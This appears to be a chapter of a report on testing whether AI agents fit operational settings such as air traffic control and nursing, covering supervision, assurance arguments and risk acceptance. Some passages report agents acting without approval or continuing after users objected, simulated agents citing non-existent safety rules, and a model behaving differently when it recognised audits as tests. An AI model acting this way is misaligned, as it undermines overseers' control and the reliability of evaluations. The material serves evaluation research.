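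Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed. The unfixed share, 61%, is close to the 60% assumed for the nurse. It would probably be higher in ordinary work, because two thirds of the study's tasks had defects, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than most people using a good agent.

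Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how careful people think they were, what they did to check the work, and whether they fixed the problem. Participants' confidence was almost no help in predicting whether they fixed it. Time was more informative, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish between these two kinds of task, which suggests that an employer could not use them to check whether a supervisor was paying attention.

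Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are a reason for tests to include long periods of good performance before anything goes wrong.

A supervisor who notices an agent's error must also decide how to respond. In an example from *When Should a Human Take Back Control* (2026), a programming agent fails to read a file because it uses the wrong path, and later reports that a piece of setup is missing although it has already seen the code for it. After the first mistake, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's next claims more closely or let it continue. Taking over after every mistake would catch the second one but would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

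Even when a person is right to intervene, the intervention may fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures in people's dealings with agents. In 60, the agent took a consequential action without pausing for approval. In 42, somebody recognised the problem but failed to regain control, most often because the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected. The collection contains only failures, so these counts do not show how often agents ignore people in normal use.

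A test of supervision should therefore follow an error from start to finish. For an agent controlling an air traffic sector, the measures might be:

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Notice | Share of the agent's errors that the controller notices while there is still time to act |
| Decide | Errors left alone, and interventions when nothing was wrong |
| Stop the agent | Whether it stops, and how quickly |
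| Recover | Separation, delays and workload after the takeover |
| Hand back | Whether the agent resumes with a correct picture of the traffic |

The three conditions are still useful here. The agent-alone condition shows what would have happened without supervision. If the supervised agent does no better, the organisation is paying a supervisor who makes no difference to safety. The human-alone condition needs a controller who has worked the sector from the beginning, because one who takes over halfway has had less time to understand the traffic.

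### Agents in live nursing

Nursing studies have produced few measurements of this kind. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for reports published up to 10 September 2026 and found 28 that qualified. They counted a system as agentic if it took more than one action towards a goal, changed a later step in response to what it learned on the way, and, where the situation called for it, used an outside resource, changed its environment or handed work to somebody else. Thirteen reports described systems that met all three criteria, four were unclear and 11 fell short. Only two of the 13 evaluated nurses and agents working together with real patients.

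One of the two was a randomised trial in an outpatient reception, with 2,164 patients in the analysis. Patients in one group talked to an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the system detected that it was uncertain. Their average satisfaction was 3.91, compared with 3.39 for patients who dealt only with nurses, and they had to repeat questions less often. But the system failed to flag six of 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, so a nurse waiting for an alert would not have seen them in time. Twenty nurses rotated between the two groups, and the analysis apparently did not account for differences between nurses or shifts.

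In the other study, an agent made 1,606 telephone calls to prepare patients for medical procedures, and a registered nurse reviewed every call. The researchers estimated that this took 8.9 minutes of a nurse's time per patient, while nurses put the usual preparation at 20 minutes. The two figures are hard to compare because the first was calculated from the times at which nurses signed reports, excluding gaps of 40 minutes or more, while the second was the nurses' own estimate. The study also had no group of patients receiving usual care at the same time.

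A third trial, of a system that did not meet all the criteria, shows how work can move elsewhere. Patients answered a chatbot's questions before seeing a specialist, and the consultation took 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. But they had already spent an average of 3.51 minutes with the chatbot, and the specialists had to read its reports.

El Arab and colleagues found no evidence in the 28 reports that an agent reduced nurses' total workload over a whole episode of care. Their review has weaknesses, including no formal assessment of the risk of bias and several reports from the same research groups. By their description, neither of the two live studies had a condition in which the agent worked without a nurse, so the results do not show how many errors the nurses' supervision prevented.

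## What evidence would show that an agent fits its operational setting

Published trials of agents in live work are still few and incomplete, so an organisation has to combine several kinds of evidence to judge whether an agent fits its setting. Some can be gathered cheaply before the agent has run. Others come closer to the real work but cost more and put people at risk if the agent fails.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
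|---|---|---|
| Check of the specification | The agent's instructions and permissions match the rules | Whether the agent follows them |
| Simulation | The agent copes with many situations, including dangerous ones | Whether the simulator omits something important |
| Trials with operators | People can supervise the agent and take over from it | Rare failures, and habits that take months to form |
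| Silent running beside live work | The agent's decisions suit real cases | What would have happened if anyone had acted on them |
| Limited live use | The arrangement works within set limits | Busier or more varied conditions |
| Monitored operation | The arrangement continues to meet its requirements | Whether the next version will do as well |

Each row includes more of the operational setting than the one above it, but later evidence doesn't replace earlier evidence. A simulator can put two airliners on converging paths a thousand times to test an agent, which would be too dangerous to do in live use.

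### Checking the specification

*Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (Metzger, 2026) proposes measuring the alignment of AI agents in software teams from their specifications, prompts and constraints, without running them. Metzger uses "alignment" to mean how faithfully an agent's scope, possible actions and constraints match what people and the project expect. An assessor would check, for example, whether the specification makes clear what information the agent needs, when it may act alone and when it must consult somebody. Metzger also wants to write a team's rules in a formal language so that software can check an agent's proposed actions against them.

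The same idea would work in air traffic control. Suppose an agent's specification lets it instruct four aircraft at once, but the sector's procedures require a voice call to each aircraft on a shared frequency. Someone could find this contradiction in an afternoon by reading the two documents side by side.

Metzger's metrics are still a research plan. The next step is to test whether different assessors give the same scores and whether a good score predicts good collaboration. Scores will probably predict collaboration less well for agents built on language models. Hawk's hand-written rules determine what it does, but an instruction may have little effect on a language model. For instance, telling GPT-4o to help users check its answers did not change its average score for doing so. Failing a specification check is therefore a good reason to stop and fix the agent, but an agent that passes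 still needs further testing.

### Simulating the crew as well as the task

In *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks*, Volkova simulated a drone crew of three agents built on the model Gemma-4. A Pilot flies the route, a Navigator manages the constraints, and a Photographer must get the required pictures. Volkova compared sessions that differed in one factor, such as fuel level, the agents' autonomy or the human operator's expertise, and scored each session on ten categories of risk.

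Some agents behaved in ways that nobody had programmed. They chose efficient but unsafe routes and disregarded the Navigator's constraints, or they followed the route but took positions that made a teammate's job impossible, sometimes citing safety rules that did not exist.

Fuel level reduced the risk of a missed anomaly by 160.7% and increased the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7%. Volkova doesn't define these percentages, and an ordinary risk cannot fall by more than 100%, so the directions are more informative than the sizes. Only three of the 22 comparisons gave a significant effect. These opposite effects still support Volkova's advice to report risks separately, because a combined score could stay the same while one risk fell and another rose.

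The human operator in these sessions was also simulated. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) described effective modelling and simulation of human-machine teams as desirable but not yet achievable "in any validated manner". Simulated operators can suggest what to look for in a trial with people, but they can't replace the trial.

### From trials with operators to live work

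Testing an AI system typically requires very many cases, while a trial with people may get tens of participants at best. Helmer and colleagues call this mismatch an unsolved problem. They also point out that many systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers seldom check whether people do.

Measuring the joint result of an agent and its operators can reverse a choice between two agents. Suppose the first agent makes the right decision 95% of the time and its operators correct 20% of its errors, for a joint result of 96%. The second is right only 90% of the time, but its operators correct 70% of its errors because they find it easier to follow, for a joint result of 97%. If the first agent's operators also overrule 2% of its correct decisions, its joint result falls to about 94%.

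In silent running, the agent receives live data and makes decisions that nobody carries out, as in Project Bluebird's planned shadow trial. This tests the agent on real cases that no tester selected. The method suits a hospital alarm better than an air traffic agent. An alarm that nobody sees does not affect the patient's care, so testers can later compare it with what happened. An air traffic clearance would have changed the traffic if it had been sent, so testers need a simulator to work out its result. Silent running does not show how staff would respond to the agent in either setting.

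Only live use can show whether an agent fits its operational setting. Van Lier and colleagues recommend treating live use as a social experiment, with small, documented steps and the option to stop. They would begin inside an organisation, such as a hospital or museum, where people already have defined roles and several of them can oversee the system. At each step, somebody decides the system's role, which norms apply and who is responsible for oversight. An air traffic unit might start by using an agent for one routine task in a quiet sector at night, and allow more traffic only after reviewing the results.

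### NLR's ten areas and rising readiness levels

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) arranges evidence by subject and by how mature the design is. The framework has ten performance areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability. Assessors rate each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence doesn't settle the rating, they record every rating that remains possible.

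The assessment is a cycle of seven steps:

1. Set the objectives, the scope and a criterion for each area.
2. Describe the people, technology, procedures and conditions, including any assumptions.
3. List what can vary, from normal reaction times to equipment failures.
4. Build critical scenarios from those variations.
5. Assess the areas in those scenarios.
6. Evaluate the results together, including their uncertainty.
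7. If uncertainty prevents a decision, improve the data or methods and return to step 5.

Designers repeat the cycle as the system matures. They track its progress on two nine-point scales, one for the technology and one for *human readiness*, which is how ready the technology is for its users. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, and levels 4 to 6 cover increasingly realistic demonstrations. At level 7, representative users test the system in its operational environment. Level 8 requires approval, and level 9 means successful use with systematic monitoring. The system should advance on both scales at roughly the same pace, because an agent can be technically mature before any controller has tried to work with it.

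Stroeve and colleagues applied the framework to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante Airport in Spain. The assistant predicts when each arriving aircraft will land and proposes an order for using the airport's single runway. When it changes the order, the display blinks for ten seconds. Controllers who disagree can clear the aircraft in a different order. If they do nothing, the new order stays on the display.

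In one critical scenario, a controller is distracted during those ten seconds. The assistant has moved a departing aircraft ahead of an arriving one. The controller looks back, hesitates, confused, and then clears the departure as the display suggests. By now the arriving aircraft is too close, and its crew has to abandon the landing. This scenario is relevant to safety and human factors, and also to liability, because a controller who followed the assistant's bad advice might be legally responsible for the result.

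The evidence for the early prototype was so thin that all three ratings remained possible in each of the five areas assessed. After testing the later prototype in eight sessions with controllers in a tower simulator, Stroeve and colleagues ruled out "unacceptable" for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability, but not for responsibility or liability. For example, nobody had defined the developers' responsibilities. The researchers concluded that the assistant was not ready for level 7.

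They call the ratings illustrative, and the one for safety looks generous. They recommend that future simulator trials include wrong advice to test whether controllers notice it. Until somebody has done this, it is hard to see how "unacceptable" can be ruled out. The depth of evidence also varied between areas, so two areas can have the same rating based on very different amounts of evidence. They estimate that the simulator study took eight people 90 days, while the analysis of responsibility, accountability and liability took two people one day and included an interview with one company director.

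The framework is good at exposing the side effects of design changes. Controllers found the assistant somewhat conservative, and it did not adapt to their individual styles. Adapting it to each controller might improve efficiency, so a designer who looked only at efficiency would probably have made the change. But colleagues would then be working with different attitudes to risk, which could disrupt teamwork and increase liability.

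The framework does not cover systems that keep learning during operation, and Stroeve and colleagues have not studied generative AI, which includes agents built on language models. In *HUCAN*, a paper from the same project, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues add that its toolbox has no methods for assuring that a machine-learning system has learned properly, and they refer readers to other work for those.

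### The Defense Department's four areas

The US Defense Department divides its tests by how much of the system they include. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, defines four areas:

- *AI model*: how the model and its data perform, given the constraints of the system and mission.
- *Systems integration*: whether the model works reliably and securely inside the larger system.
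- *Human systems integration*: whether the capability helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions.
- *Operational*: how the capability performs on representative missions, in a realistic environment and against realistic adversaries.

For an air traffic agent, a model test might measure how well the agent predicts climb rates. An integration test would check whether radar data reach the agent in time, and a human systems test would check whether a controller can follow its plans. An operational test would cover a whole shift, including bad weather and equipment faults. If the agent then failed to separate two aircraft, the earlier results would help locate the cause.

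These areas resemble the four levels of evidence that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for claims about alignment. They also fit well with NLR's framework, which covers the qualities a test examined, because they identify the parts of the arrangement it covered. A table with the department's four areas as rows and NLR's ten as columns would quickly show, for instance, that a team had tested the model's security but not whether an outsider could deceive the controller.

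Organisations can also change an agent's job in response to test results. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, recommends that tests of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust inform both the system's developers and the people who plan how to use it. If controllers can supervise an agent with eight aircraft but not with 12, the easiest remedy may be to limit it to eight.

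### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, and its true failure rate is *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

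| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Three clean runs therefore don't rule out that an agent fails most of the time. An agent with a 63% failure rate would pass three runs in a row about one time in 20.

The 30,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 15,000 hours if each were a half-hour exercise. Computers can run many exercises at once, but an instructor working 1,600 hours a year would need more than nine years to watch them all. If one trial failed, about 47,000 trials would be needed in total.

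Trials with people are rarely independent. Suppose 30 controllers each complete 20 takeovers without a failure. If all 600 takeovers were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.5%. But a controller who finds one takeover difficult is more likely to find the next one difficult. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, if the correlation between the same controller's trials is 0.1. The 600 takeovers then count as about 207, and the bound rises to 1.4%.

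The bound also applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. Thirty thousand failure-free runs in fine weather are no evidence of how the agent performs in thunderstorms. A failure rate that sounds low may still mean frequent failures. A unit that issues 2,000 clearances a day would have a failure about every five days if one clearance in 10,000 failed.

### What an instructor adds to a count

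An expert can learn more from watching how the agent works in a few runs than from counting its failures. Falcon kept all its aircraft separated in three exercises, but its assessor found several situations in which their safety depended on a later instruction.

Suppose that an agent gives 50 clearances in each exercise, that one clearance in 50 has this fault, and that one faulty clearance in 200 leads to a loss of separation because the later instruction does not come in time. There is then one loss of separation in every 10,000 clearances. Over three exercises, a tester who counts only losses of separation has a 1.5% chance of seeing any, while an instructor who recognises the fault has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

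A clean report from the instructor is also stronger evidence than three clean runs. If the instructor finds no faults in 150 independent clearances, the upper bound on the fault rate is 2%. If one fault in 200 leads to a loss of separation, the upper bound on the rate of losses is 1 in 10,000 clearances. Without the instructor, establishing the same bound would take 30,000 clearances with no loss of separation.

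This conclusion depends mostly on the figure of one in 200, which would need support from incident records or simulations. It also requires the instructor to recognise the fault reliably, but the instructors in the Bluebird study agreed only moderately with each other. Losses of separation can also have causes that a review of the agent's technique would not reveal, such as a frozen radar feed, so a tester needs the count of losses as well as the instructor's judgement.

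### An assurance argument for an air traffic agent

An *assurance argument* is a written case that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to known doubts. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a process based on such claims for AI in the US Defense Department. They hope it will help the department field useful systems quickly without overlooking critical risks.

An air traffic unit might want to make this claim: "Version 4 of the agent, supervised by a controller validated for this sector, meets every mandatory requirement with up to 12 aircraft outside severe weather." The argument could have five parts:

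| Part of the argument | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator need: the controller can take over within 90 seconds | 59 clean takeovers at unpredictable moments, with controllers from different watches | Takeovers become too slow after a long quiet period |
| Institutional requirement: each clearance keeps aircraft apart without further instructions | Instructors' reports on new exercises, and simulations that continue without further clearances | Instructors find repeated unsafe clearances |
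| Domain assumption: aircraft and pilots behave as the simulator predicts | Comparison with recorded flights | Real aircraft climb more slowly than the simulator allows |
| Domain assumption: controllers stay in practice | Duty records and regular sessions without the agent | Controllers' unaided performance declines |
| Configuration: the unit uses the version it tested | Version records | Somebody changes the model, scaffold or procedures without new tests |

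All five parts have to hold. Even if the unit were 95% sure of each one, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 77% sure of them all. More evidence about takeovers would help little if the main doubt were about climb rates.

A finding can defeat the argument without showing that the claim is false. If the controllers had secretly known when each takeover was coming, they might still be able to take over in time on an ordinary shift, but the 59 successes would no longer be evidence of it. The unit should list the findings that would defeat its argument before it runs the tests, because people who want the agent approved will find it easier to explain away a bad result if the list is made afterwards.

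The published evidence about Hawk would not be enough to complete this argument. Hawk failed its latest examination on safety, and because it was tested alone, the results include no takeovers.

### A good record on a different requirement

Even a great deal of evidence that an agent meets one requirement may not help show that it meets another. Suppose a driverless-taxi company analyses many millions of miles of driving and finds that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Several of the cars then drive into a stretch of road that a construction crew has closed, but nobody is hurt.

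The crash analysis measures how often people get hurt. Obeying road closures is a separate requirement, and a car that violates it without hurting anyone does not change the injury rate. The total mileage also does not show how many closures the cars encountered. If they had encountered 30 and handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on their failure rate at closures would still be about 10%.

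The crash figure comes from the company and depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Even an independent study of crashes with a perfect comparison group would not show whether the cars handle road closures properly. Testing that would require presenting the cars with many kinds of closure, including ones that police improvise with parked vehicles, and asking road crews and officers whether the cars responded as they needed.

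The cars' mistake doesn't refute the crash result. A regulator could reasonably keep the cars off the kind of road where they made the mistake and let them keep driving elsewhere.

### When evidence stops applying

An agent that met a requirement last year may no longer meet it if the setting has changed. The assistant at Alicante learned to predict landing times from about 1,000 hours of training simulations specific to that airport's approaches. Stroeve and colleagues warn that it may be less reliable in unusual winds or with military aircraft, and another airport would need its own data. In the session that Helmer and colleagues report, Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory said that testing must be repeated whenever the context of use or operational environment changes.

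Updates to the agent cause a similar problem. If a developer replaces the model in version 4 after 30,000 clean trials, those trials are evidence about an agent the unit no longer uses. Part of the assurance argument still holds, because pilots respond as quickly as before. But a new model could affect nearly everything the agent decides, while a change to the display might affect only takeovers.

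The unit does not always have to repeat all 30,000 trials. It could run both versions on the same recorded traffic and ask instructors to examine every case where they differ. If there are few differences, that is a reason to give the old results some weight. This does not work for an agent that keeps learning while in use, because there is no fixed version to compare. Stroeve and colleagues exclude such systems for much the same reason.

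An agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. For an agent built on such a model, the unit should compare decisions made in examinations with those from silent running and live use. This may become harder because, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

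### How much misalignment is tolerable?

No realistic amount of testing can show that an agent will never fail. Van Lier and colleagues therefore argue that developers should try to reduce misalignment and also ask when it is acceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground. Some children will fall whatever the design, but the builder can limit the height of the climbing frame, put soft ground beneath it and remove sharp edges.

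The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk is judged acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues note that the Act does not fully settle the principles for that judgement, and they propose three conditions.

The residual risk must be *limited*. This depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up. An agent's occasional failure to deliver an aircraft at the right level may be tolerable if the next controller always has time to correct it, but a much rarer failure that could cause a collision may not be.

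The risk must also be justified to the people concerned. A low risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. Van Lier and colleagues ask who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or compensation.

Finally, the judgement must remain *open to reassessment*. As summers have become hotter, children have burned themselves on playground equipment that was safe when it was installed. Similarly, an unchanged agent could stop fitting an air traffic unit if traffic grows or controllers' skills decline.

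These conditions explain why a high average score is not enough, but they do not set a threshold, so two careful groups could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is sufficiently limited. A common approach is to require that the new arrangement be no worse than the old one, as Stroeve and colleagues did at Alicante. This is useful, but it can hide a transfer of risk. For example, an agent might halve the number of incidents while leaving controllers legally responsible for mistakes they had little chance of preventing.

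Van Lier and colleagues wrote their framework for robots that continue to learn, and left systems based on language models to future work. The three conditions do not require an agent to have a body, so they should also apply to those systems. Their advice on matching a robot's appearance to its abilities is less relevant to an agent that appears only as text on a controller's display.

### Who may accept the risk?

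Van Lier and colleagues give this decision to a group that knows the setting, including practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. They call this stage context alignment. The group starts from the developers' account of what the system can do and what remains unknown about it. It then lists the ways the system might not suit its role or surroundings, and judges how likely and how serious each is. Finally, it can accept the residual risk, reject the system for that setting, or set conditions that would make the risk acceptable.

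One possible condition is to change the setting to suit the machine, for example by giving it a separate area to work in. Van Lier and colleagues would allow this only when the system is the preferred way to do the job and the job is worth doing. Otherwise, the developers should improve the system, because changing the setting may impose extra work and new restrictions on staff for a machine that does the job worse than they do.

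Van Lier and colleagues say that whether a risk is justified depends partly on who has the power to accept it, but they leave the decision to a group made up largely of experts. Experts are well placed to estimate how often an agent will fail, but this does not give them special authority to decide that other people should bear the consequences.

In air traffic control, the employer may benefit from lower costs, while passengers bear the risk of a collision and controllers may bear the blame. Neither the employer nor the developer should therefore be able to decide alone that the risk is acceptable. Passengers cannot take part in the decision, so the regulator has to set the limit on risk for them. Controllers should themselves agree to the terms of supervision before the trial begins, including who is liable if they follow the agent's advice.

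The group that accepts a risk should also state in advance what would make it withdraw that acceptance. For instance, a unit could decide to suspend the agent after two unsafe clearances in a month, and let the controller on duty suspend it sooner. Someone outside the project should check the records, because the people who approved the agent have a reason to see each failure as an exception.
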